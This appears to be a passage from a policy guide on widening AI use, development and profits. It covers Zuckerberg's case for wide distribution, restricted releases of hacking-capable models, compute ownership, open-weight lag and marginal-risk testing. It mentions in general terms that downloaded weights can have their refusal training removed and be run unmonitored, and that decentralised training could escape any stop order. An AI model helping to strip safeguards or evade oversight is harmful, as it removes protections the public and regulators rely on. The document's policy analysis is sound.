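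In 2026 AI companies applied similar reasoning to models that are good at hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it did not offer the model to the public. It first gave access, through an initiative called Project Glasswing, to large technology and security companies, the Linux Foundation and several dozen other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic said that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that defenders needed time to fix them before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI relied more on vetting individual users, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber that let security professionals verify their identity and then use its models for sensitive defensive work.

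Zuckerberg makes the broadest case against restrictions like these, though he names neither company. He argues that limiting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralisation, and that it would be most dangerous for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. The Mythos release was less restrictive than that, since dozens of outside organisations got the model, but a private company still chose whose systems would be repaired first. Large software makers are a sensible choice because their repairs protect millions of customers. But a small hospital, or a government that the company overlooked, would have had no obvious way to appeal.

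Restricting a tool does not always restrict its benefits. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery software that a few laboratories could run while everyone got the medicines. Similarly, if a software maker uses a restricted model to find a security flaw and sends out a fix, every customer is safer without using the model.

This works when the benefit can be separated from the tool. It works less well for tutoring or legal advice, where people benefit by using the model themselves. It also depends on the approved users, who might charge too much for a medicine or never look for a cure for a disease that mainly affects poor people. In security, it leaves out what Zuckerberg calls the "long tail" of systems. No large company will repair a clinic's home-made booking page, so somebody at the clinic would need access to a capable model. A sensible compromise would be to give the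 clinic a tool that scans only systems the clinic can prove it owns.

### Zuckerberg's case for wide distribution

Zuckerberg's essay is about superintelligence, by which he means AI that exceeds human abilities. It contains an unusually full argument that wide use is itself a safety measure:

1. People have conflicting values, so no single superintelligence could serve everyone's interests.
2. Anyone who controlled the only superintelligence could dominate everybody else.
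3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another when power is balanced, as they do in a democracy.
4. So the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence.

Zuckerberg supports this with two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. Likewise, if only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to strengthen every system.

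He accepts that criminals and terrorists may use AI, but argues that defenders, including the police and the military, will have more compute and so get more intelligence out of the same models. In some cases they will have better models too.

The argument is strongest against secrecy. If one company or government had a far more capable AI than anyone else, outsiders would have trouble checking what it did, and its good intentions would be a poor safeguard. But the danger of extreme concentration doesn't show that the widest possible distribution is safest. Many arrangements lie in between, such as several competing companies under public supervision, with vetted access to the most dangerous capabilities. Whether Zuckerberg's arrangement is safer than those depends on premises that the thought experiments assume.

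### Does defence gain as much as attack?

A courtroom is a favourable example for Zuckerberg because both sides argue under the same rules, each can answer the other, and a judge decides. A break-in has no judge, and an intruder needs only one weakness that the defender has missed.

Defenders also have advantages. They can see their own code, search it for flaws before releasing it, and protect every user of a program with a single repair. Zuckerberg points out that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws. He also mentions that Hugging Face, the start-up that coordinated BLOOM, relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. These are good reasons to think that defenders need wide access, but they don't show how much the same access helps attackers.

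Repairs also take time to spread. If a model found a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use, and 90% of them installed the repair within a week, which would be quick, 1,000 would still be exposed, and attackers could use the repair to find the flaw. Zuckerberg may be right that wide access will "definitively" make systems more secure once most of the world's code is verifiably secure, but we can infer little from that about the years before then.

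Zuckerberg's own near-term proposals would give defenders a head start, as the Mythos release did. He wants AI companies to give the government intermediate versions of new models during training, so that engineers can harden critical systems before the public gets the finished model. Unlike the Mythos release, his plan would give the head start to the government, and he doesn't want it to delay the public release. If hardening takes longer than the rest of the training, either the release has to wait or the public gets the model before critical systems are ready. He accepts that more time might be justified when American companies are well ahead of foreign ones, so the disagreement is more about how long to wait than about whether defenders should get access first.

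### Would everyone have comparable compute?

The thought experiments assume that everyone has the same AI lawyer, whereas under Meta's plan everyone has a free version and some people buy more. If a tenant's agent can work on a case for a minute and the landlord's can work on it for a week, the landlord may have about as much of an advantage in court as before.

The size of the landlord's advantage depends on how much the extra compute helps. Frazier cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time. If a modest amount of compute produces advice that good, the tenant gains a great deal and the landlord's extra week may add little. That would be the best evidence for Zuckerberg's optimism. But the study compared answers to set questions, and a real case also involves finding documents and responding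 to an opponent who is doing the same.

Zuckerberg's two uses of the balance of power are also in tension. He wants the balance to favour individuals over governments and companies, but he relies on police and military defenders having more compute than the people they guard against. A government with enough compute to stop every serious criminal could also use it against its critics. Courts and elections would have to prevent that, because wide access to AI would not be enough.

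Zuckerberg himself identifies the largest threat to the balance, which is that an AI that improves its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If a company with 5% of the world's compute achieved that and kept the method secret, it would have the equivalent of more than five times everyone else's compute combined. Billions of people could have personal agents and still be far outmatched. Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and other companies to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. This safeguard would depend on companies keeping their promise about how they use their compute, and on nobody making a breakthrough far ahead of the rest.

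A billion agents that run on the same model are likely to share its flaws, so they may not catch one another's mistakes. Zuckerberg says it would help to have several companies whose models have different values. He also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of making agents serve their users. But people often adopt software whose faults they can't see, and a flaw that appears only in rare situations could go unnoticed despite heavy everyday use.

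### Are biological risks like cyber risks?

A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to millions of computers, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to people while a contagious disease spreads. Wide access to AI would help researchers develop treatments faster, but an attacker would not have to wait for clinical trials.

Zuckerberg treats this risk with more caution than the others and says there are few precedents to judge it by. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. If harmful examples begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy".

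The historical record is some comfort, but perhaps mass harm has been rare because the few people who wanted to cause it mostly lacked the skill, which a capable model could supply. If one in ten million of a billion users had such intentions, that would be 100 people, and a defence that stopped 99 of them could still fail disastrously. Waiting for examples is a bad way to manage a harm whose first example could be a pandemic, though it is reasonable for harms that are frequent and small.

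Zuckerberg also proposes tighter control of dangerous physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. Both are good ideas, and neither requires giving everyone advanced biological capabilities first. A government could adopt both, test whether they work and then widen access. In the meantime, the drug-discovery model that Seger and colleagues describe would deliver many of the benefits. The case for wide access is therefore weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, and a proposal that covers "AI" in general should treat the two fields separately.

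### Goodman's reply, and an answer to it

In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026), Ellen Goodman raises a different objection, that giving everyone an agent does not give everyone power if a few companies own the machines the agents run on. Those companies will decide how to divide the compute, and every personal agent will depend on them. Goodman says Zuckerberg worries about government tyranny but overlooks concentrated private power, against which his main safeguard amounts to "trust us".

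The essay does contain one check on the company. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This puts some limit on Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, but gives users no say over prices, refusals or how compute is allocated.

The best answer to Goodman is that people can depend on a company and still be better off and more powerful. A tenant who gets legal help from Meta's agent depends on Meta, but is in a stronger position against the landlord than a tenant with no help. People also depend on electricity companies, and few would be freer without electricity. The important question is whether the provider can exploit the dependence, which is much harder if customers can easily switch to a competitor.

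This answer works for most everyday uses. It is weakest when the user's opponent is the provider, for example if the tenant wanted to sue Meta, or when all the providers want the same thing. It also requires that people can switch providers in practice. An agent that has spent years learning someone's finances, health and habits would be hard to replace unless the user could take that information along. Even then, rival services might rent chips from the same few owners, though this matters more for people who want to build AI.

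Goodman's remedies address some of this. They include rules against discrimination between customers, duties to connect with rival services, and common-carrier obligations, which require a company to serve everyone on fair terms, as telephone companies have long had to. Such rules would make the electricity comparison much more convincing, because regulators already limit what many electricity companies can charge and whom they can cut off. The rules would need an exception for dangerous misuse, or a provider might have to keep serving someone who was writing malware. They would also need an appeal process, so that companies couldn't use the exception against customers they just disliked.

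### What to check in a proposal

For a proposal to widen use, these are the questions most likely to change the verdict:

- **What is stopping the intended users?** If they lack a connection or a model in their language, cheaper subscriptions won't reach them.
- **How much use does each person get, and of which model?** "Free access" could mean five questions a day to a small model. It also matters whom the provider cuts off first when demand is high.
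- **Do people need a good result, or a better one than an opponent's?** A basic allowance may be enough for translation and far too little for a lawsuit.
- **Which capabilities come with it?** A general chatbot is a different proposition from a model that can find new software flaws or help design a pathogen. For the dangerous ones, ask whether a few vetted users could produce the benefit for everyone.
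- **What happens when the provider says no?** Users need notice, a way to appeal and a way to move their data elsewhere.
- **If wide access is supposed to make people safer, how quickly can defenders act?** The claim needs evidence that repairs or treatments reach people before attacks do.

Frazier's Token Floor does fairly well on these questions. It lets people choose among providers, and it is aimed at a country where most people are already online. Its weak points are the supply of chips and the meaning of "certified". If certification covered only price and reliability, the government could end up paying for access to capabilities that a cautious provider would restrict to vetted users. Congress could avoid this by limiting the allowance to models that have passed safety tests. Maria could still get most of what she needs, such as translation, business planning and help with her lease.

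## Judging proposals to widen AI development

A developer can decide what a model learns, what it refuses and who else gets a copy, while someone who uses a hosted model can only send it requests. Proposals to widen development offer chips, downloadable models, data or training so that more people can make those decisions. But "access for developers" covers at least four activities, and a grant that is generous for one can be useless for another.

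### Four activities that people call development

Developers train both frontier and small models from scratch, but a small model costs less to train and usually does a narrower job. Fine-tuning requires either an existing model's weights or a provider that offers it as a service. Studying a model means finding out what it can do, how it works inside or where it fails. Some researchers can do that by querying a hosted model, while others need the weights.

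The compute needed for these activities varies by a factor of more than a billion. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. The other figures in the table use the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token for training and two for inference. The last column assumes an H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that researchers often use as a unit of compute, doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

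| Activity | Example | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 years |
| Training a small model | 10 billion parameters, a trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 5 years |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | The same small model, 100 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 hours |
| Studying a model | The same small model writing 10,000 test answers of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁷ | About 10 minutes |

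Real projects can differ from these examples by a factor of a hundred. Holding a model with hundreds of billions of parameters in memory takes several chips, and studying how training shapes a model may require training dozens of small ones. Still, a single research group can usually afford to fine-tune and study models, a university or start-up with some money can train a small one, and only a few companies and governments can train frontier models.

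Developers can rarely produce a good model with only enough compute for one training run, because they first have to test different data, designs and settings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and that other AI companies show the same pattern. A proposal that offers a university "enough compute to train a model" should therefore state how many failed attempts the budget covers.

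The frontier also moves quickly, so a fund with a constant budget falls behind. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If both trends continue, the gap between the compute used at the frontier and the compute a constant budget can buy will grow by a factor of about 3.4 every year (5 ÷ 1.49). The first notable model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. On current trends, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If a government had promised in early 2025 to pay for a model of that size, it would have been promising a frontier model, but on these trends a model of that size would no longer be at the frontier two years later.

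A fund that falls behind the frontier can still buy better models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. That is enough for a hospital that wants to sort scans, but not for a country that wants to match the leading AI companies.

### Who owns the chips

People often call the gap between the largest technology companies and everyone else the "compute divide". Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is based on a dataset of chip purchases that misses some owners, and it converts different chips into H100 equivalents by their maximum speed, which is only a rough guide to how useful they are. If the estimates are off by a few points, the five companies still own well over half of the world's AI compute, but the true rise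 could be noticeably smaller or larger than eight points.

The divide between countries is at least as wide. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of this compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American owners.

AI developers can use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Companies used much of the rest to recommend videos and products or to run software for cloud customers. So a university that can't get chips mostly lacks money and a good place in the queue for them. A public programme can help with both without building a chip factory.

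David Widder and co-authors argued in 2024 that open-weight models don't remove the inequality in compute. Someone who downloads a model gets the product of an enormous training run but not the means to repeat it, and still has to rent chips, often from the same few companies, to run the model for many users. Companies can also gain a reputation for openness while withholding the training data and much else, a practice known as "openwashing". Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, counts openwashing and the shortage of compute among the main obstacles to communities running AI for themselves.

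The argument is right about frontier training but weaker for the other activities. In the table, training a frontier model takes about 80 million times as much compute as fine-tuning a small one. A clinic that could never train a capable model can adapt one in an afternoon if its weights are public. Open weights therefore narrow the gap in what people can build this year, but the largest companies still decide what the next generation of models will be like and whether anyone can download it.

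### What existing programmes provide

Most public programmes aim at researchers and small companies. The table follows Nagar and Eaves's survey in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (2025), except for India's original target, which comes from Carnegie Endowment (2024).

| Programme | What it provides | To whom | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, US | Time on government supercomputers, plus cloud credits; about 5,000 H100s' worth | Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits, some small businesses | 26 companies and non-profits take part, and some, such as Microsoft and Nvidia, donate resources |
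| EuroHPC, EU | Time on shared supercomputers; a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027 | Academics, public bodies, companies | Free, but companies must publish their results |
| IndiaAI Mission | A cloud marketplace; the first target was 10,000 chips, and it now has more than 38,000 | Researchers, students, entrepreneurs | "Affordable" prices, with public money behind them |
| China Computing Net | A linked grid of AI computing centres and supercomputers | Universities and companies | Users pay, much as they would for electricity |
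| CalCompute, California | A planned public cluster | Researchers and start-ups | Undecided; the bill behind it, SB 53, only set up a commission to study the idea |

Nagar and Eaves give an economic reason for these programmes. Scientific knowledge is a public good, meaning that nobody can be shut out from using it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A university therefore captures little of the value of its discoveries, and can't outbid a company that expects to earn back what it spends on chips. This argument supports grants to people who publish their work. It is a much weaker reason to give cheap compute to a start-up that keeps its results private, although a government may have other reasons to want start-ups. EuroHPC's publishing rule deals with this well, because companies can stay in the scheme and the public still gets a public good from it.

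NAIRR's main weakness is its size. Nagar and Eaves consider its capacity too small for the yearly needs of American researchers, let alone anyone else. With 5,000 H100s each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole programme would need about eight years to repeat the Grok 4 training run, and no other researcher could use it during that time. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, 300 times as much as NAIRR. NAIRR could train the small model in the table in about eight hours. It is therefore a serious way to widen three of the four activities, but it cannot widen the fourth.

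Canada's federal government made a larger commitment in November 2026, when it pledged 500 megawatts of "sovereign" AI compute, partly because larger buyers are crowding out small start-ups (Nichols, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*). OpenAI ran the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 500 megawatts would power about 460,000 H100s, or roughly 90 times NAIRR's capacity. If one user got all of it, that would be enough for a training run on the scale of Grok 4 in about a month. But OpenAI added more than twice as much power in 2025 alone, and a pledge takes years to become a working data centre.

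A grant doesn't necessarily make the owners of compute less powerful. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports critics' doubts about large public investments in such a concentrated sector. The institute wants governments to combine these investments with policies that shape the market. If a ministry buys its researchers time on a hyperscaler's cloud, the hyperscaler gains as well as the researchers. Donated credits have the further drawback that the donor can stop giving them.

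Private groups have begun to pool compute too. Amp, a Californian start-up founded by the investor Anjney Midha, has raised more than $1.3 billion to buy computing power from data centres and share it among start-ups, universities and others (The Star, *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’*, 2026). Start-ups that join contribute money, data or their own models. Liam Fedus, who runs one of the members, says the main benefit is bargaining power, because data-centre operators take a large joint order more seriously than a small one.

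Midha compares Amp to an electricity grid. The comparison helps explain how members share, but a grid company usually has a legal duty to connect people, while Amp chooses its members. Joint buying also doesn't produce any chips. If supply is short, Amp's members may get chips sooner, and a university that didn't join may wait longer as a result.

Chips and weights also need different kinds of sharing. Any number of people can copy the same weights, but only one person can use a given hour on a chip, so someone must decide who goes first. A programme that doesn't explain how it decides will tend to favour people who are good at writing applications.

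### Why nobody can take back open weights

A model's host can't stop criminals from misusing weights that people have already downloaded. Users can run their copies privately, without monitoring, and can modify them, including by undoing the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Releasing a safer version doesn't fix this, because anyone can keep using the old one.

Regulators have been slow to adapt to this. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly didn't cover open ones at the time of the article. Open models seem to need such review more, because a mistake about open weights is permanent, while a mistake in reviewing a hosted model does harm only until the provider corrects it.

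The two possible errors also differ in whether they can be reversed. A developer that holds back a model's weights for three months can still release them afterwards, but it can't take them back once they are released. This is a good reason to test open-weight models more thoroughly before release. It doesn't show that developers should never release them, because people who could have used a model go without it while it is held back.

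*Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that most people still can't afford the chips to run many copies of a large model, so governments can intervene at the data centre even when they can't control the weights. The chip limit applies to the biggest models, and much less to models that fit on a laptop.

Since refusals are so easy to lose, a developer may do better to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by omitting the relevant material from its training data. This is likely to be hard for hacking, because breaking into software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing it. Omitting material could work better for subjects that overlap less with useful work, though a determined user might still add the missing knowledge back.

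### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models lag far behind closed ones, defenders have time to prepare for each new capability before anyone can download it. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, an earlier estimate | General capability, from many benchmarks combined | 3 months on average |
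| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | The same | 4 months on average |

Open models appear further behind on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* used about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8–10 months on the eight private ones and 4–6 months on the nine public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably closer to the lag a user would notice. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider range, 6–18 months, and treats it as stable over the years.

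For security, open models' lag in hacking ability matters more than their average lag across all skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short, narrow tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

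Models a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's result because closed models improved so much in spring 2026. AISI counts the improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest it has seen.

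A lag of four to seven months after April would have ended between August and November. That range shouldn't be treated as a forecast, since open models may take longer to match a big jump than a small one. But a ministry planning to protect hospitals should plan on a timescale of months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

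So far, the effect on ordinary people has been hard to see. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The result is reassuring about fraud and stolen accounts over one summer, but a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies, and three months is a short time for criminals to change how they work.

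### What small models can already do

People can cause some harms without a frontier model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examined test scores for more than 5,000 open models. It found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. The best model scored only 52%, and developers may have tuned some models to the tests, so the study is better evidence of how fast models are shrinking than of how good they are.

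Puri then estimated how much compute an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Each estimate started from a real case, such as the automated disinformation around the Brexit vote. Puri broke the case into the texts, images and recordings involved, measured the compute needed to produce each on an older data-centre chip, and ran simulations to allow for unknown details. Nearly all the campaigns could have run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more compute than the highest estimates required.

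These figures show what an attacker could produce, not what would succeed. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out the campaigns, though other experiments make it plausible. In one that Puri cites, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised deepfake faces only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A fraudster also needs bank accounts, victims' details and a way to avoid the police, none of which compute provides.

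Puri's comparison with honest work is useful for judging compute programmes. Predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation systems all took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop a fraudster would also stop a biologist. Withholding research grants wouldn't prevent these harms either, because a fraudster needs only a good home computer. Banks and phone companies are better placed to prevent the harms.

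### Training over the internet

Frontier developers normally train models on tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. Usually, many copies of the model learn from different parts of the data and frequently combine what they have learned. Newer algorithms let the copies combine their results far less often, which cuts communication by up to a factor of 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. This makes it possible to train over ordinary internet connections.

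Two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have used this method to train models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. The copies of one model, INTELLECT-1, combined their results only once every 38 minutes. The models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though their developers were mainly trying to show that the method works.

People without a data centre could pool their chips to train a model and own it together. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, although training a model is a different kind of work and would use them less efficiently. Hospitals could also train a shared model without sending patients' records to one another.

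The same features make such a project hard to stop. If no central organiser exists and the network replaces any computer that drops out, a government that discovers a dangerous training run has no one to contact to stop it. No project was this decentralised by 2025, but some of the start-ups want theirs to be.

For now, decentralised training is a way to train small models. INTELLECT-1, with ten billion parameters, is in the second row of the compute table, thousands of times below the frontier. Better algorithms for slow connections won't necessarily close the gap, because the largest companies can also use them to link several data centres. A proposal to fund decentralised training should therefore get credit for widening ownership and protecting data, but little for challenging the leading companies.

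### What more developers could add

Outside scrutiny is the gain that matters most for safety. A researcher with the weights can look inside a model, run a test thousands of times and publish the result without asking the developer. A downloaded model also stays the same, so others can repeat the experiment, whereas a provider can change or retire a hosted model at any time. CAISI and AISI could both examine GLM-5.2 and compare their findings, even though a Chinese company made it. Researchers can do a lot of this work with modest compute, so grants for studying models are unusually good value.

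Scrutiny helps only if people do it and others act on what they find. If a researcher finds a serious flaw in an open-weight model, its developer can fix the next version but not the copies already in use. Publishing the flaw may then help attackers as much as users. Vetted researchers could do some of the same work on a closed model if the company gives them access and can't suppress their findings.

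Open models also help defenders directly, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face during its security incident. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated and observes that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. They could both be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

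Additional developers could also serve people whom large companies neglect. A company that sells to the whole world has little commercial reason to perfect its model in a language with 200,000 speakers. A local university might do so with one chip and a good collection of texts, if it can start from an open model. BLOOM, the volunteers' model in 46 languages, shows that people will do such work when a government supplies the computers. But the texts are often harder to get than the chips, and fine-tuning can't fully make up for a base model trained on very little text in the language. A proposal that pays only for compute may therefore not help these communities.

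Finally, developers who have the weights depend less on any one company. If a city runs a model on its own machines, no company can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or close the city's account. But the city still depends on others to publish newer models, and its copy will slowly go out of date if companies stop releasing weights. This is another form of Widder's point about inequality.

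### The marginal-risk test

An open model might help someone write a phishing email, but so might a search engine, an older open model or a friend. The marginal-risk test asks how much danger the new access adds to what people can already do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* recommends it for judging decentralised AI. Kapoor and colleagues, who set it out for open models in 2024, divided it into six steps:

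1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the new model.
3. Find out which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of novices could complete some dangerous task with a search engine, 5% with the best existing open model and 6% with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is one percentage point. Someone who compared it only with a search engine would attribute four points to it, but three of those come from the existing model, which is already on thousands of hard drives.

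The test also applies to chips. At $3 an hour each, 100 H100s cost about $216,000 for 30 days, so a grant of that size gives a well-funded criminal nothing they couldn't already rent. It could help a poor one, but Puri's campaigns need far less. For fine-tuning and studying models, public compute probably adds little misuse risk beyond what people can already rent or buy. A grant of tens of thousands of chips for several months could add more, because very few people can rent that much, and the recipient might produce a capability that nobody outside the leading companies has.

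A fair comparison of AI models has to include their safeguards as well as their scores, because what is compared can decide the result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than closed models that anyone could already pay to use. Judged on ability alone, it added nothing. But the providers of those models can watch for attackers and cut them off, so the weaker model may be more useful to someone planning a crime.

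The evidence is also thinnest where the possible harm is greatest. Researchers can count phishing emails, but they can't run a trial to see whether a model helps people start an epidemic. Instead, they test things like whether it helps novices answer laboratory questions, then guess how much of that help would carry over to a real laboratory. When the estimated increase in risk is small but uncertain, and the harm would be enormous, "no evidence of marginal risk" is a weak reason to release a model permanently.

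The risk also changes after the test. For years, people will fine-tune the weights on new data and combine them with better tools. Defences will improve too, so the risk could rise or fall, but the developer can't take the weights back once they are released.

Competition makes the test easier to abuse. A developer may argue that a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months anyway, so its own release adds only four months of risk. Even if that is true, four months can be long enough to repair a lot of software. If the rival reasons the same way, each developer can use the other's expected release to justify its own.

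Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raises some risk by 5% over the one before, each may pass assessment, but together they raise it by 63%. An assessor can guard against this by comparing each new model with those people could download at a fixed date, such as two years earlier, as well as with those they could download last month.

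## Judging proposals to share AI profits

Unlike widening AI development and some ways of widening AI use, sharing profits need not cause proliferation. A government can send everyone money without giving anyone a model or a chip. Similarly, a company that trains a model that could help someone make a pathogen can keep the weights in a guarded data centre, sell the medicines that come out of the model, and still give away half its profits.

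People could spend the money on compute, but $1,000 buys only about 330 hours on an H100, and the companies that rent out chips can still check their customers. The harder questions are whether the money will arrive and how receiving it would change what people want from AI policy.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract, long before they are enormously rich, to give away part of any enormous profits. It suggests counting annual profits as a "windfall" once they reach about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. That would be $1.2 trillion in a world economy of $120 trillion. The paper found no company in history that had reached 1%. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made about 0.06%.

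Their illustrative schedule works like income tax bands, so each rate applies only to the profits within its band.

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues work through the case of a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

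1. The first 0.1% of world product is $268 billion, on which the company owes nothing.
2. The next 0.9% is $2.412 trillion. At 1%, it owes $24.12 billion.
3. The remaining profits are $2.32 trillion. At 20%, it owes $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion for the year, just under 10% of the company's profits. Divided equally among 10 billion people, that would be about $49 each, which is a significant amount in Malawi but not in Norway.

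The 1% band raises little money, but a company that has paid small sums for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The small payments also give the organisation that distributes the money some practice before the sums become huge.

A company might sign a pledge to share windfall profits in order to attract staff, please customers and make harsher taxes less likely. Signing is also cheap while a windfall remains unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They discount future payments by 10% a year, roughly the rate that investors in software companies use, and estimate the present cost of the pledge at about $650 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015.

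Companies may become less willing to make this promise as a windfall becomes more likely. By the same arithmetic, if the payments were 10 years away and had a 10% chance of happening, the promise would cost about $170 billion, some 260 times as much. Directors of American companies are also legally required to act in their company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should accept the clause because its expected cost is low, but that argument gets weaker as the chance of a windfall rises. They describe the project as time-sensitive for a similar reason.

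A company that has signed a contract to share its AI profits might try to avoid its obligations. It could move the profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should cover the whole corporate group. It could also sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so the seller's shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid.

Competition is a more difficult problem because investors may prefer a company that hasn't promised to share its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could give non-voting shares instead of cash, and raise money by selling new shares with a prior claim on the profits. This would protect fundraising because new investors would be paid before the public, but a company that kept raising money could leave the public with much less.

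### A public wealth fund

The public wealth fund proposed in OpenAI's April 2026 paper would invest in AI companies and a wider range of businesses that use AI, and could pay every American citizen a share of the returns. OpenAI leaves the most important detail, how to "seed" the fund, for policymakers and AI companies to work out together. If the government bought the shares with tax money, citizens would be paying for their own dividend, whereas existing shareholders would pay if companies gave the fund its shares.

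In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels points to a more definite plan that Altman has proposed elsewhere. Companies above a certain valuation would give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If a company paid in new shares and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 22% of the company after 10 years and about half after 27.

The fund would own the shares, and citizens would have a claim on its earnings. The passage that proposes the fund includes a promise of returns but doesn't mention votes in the companies or in the fund itself.

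By July, OpenAI was in early talks to give the US government 5% of the company, and other leading AI companies were expected to do the same, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). OpenAI executives suggested copying the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it.

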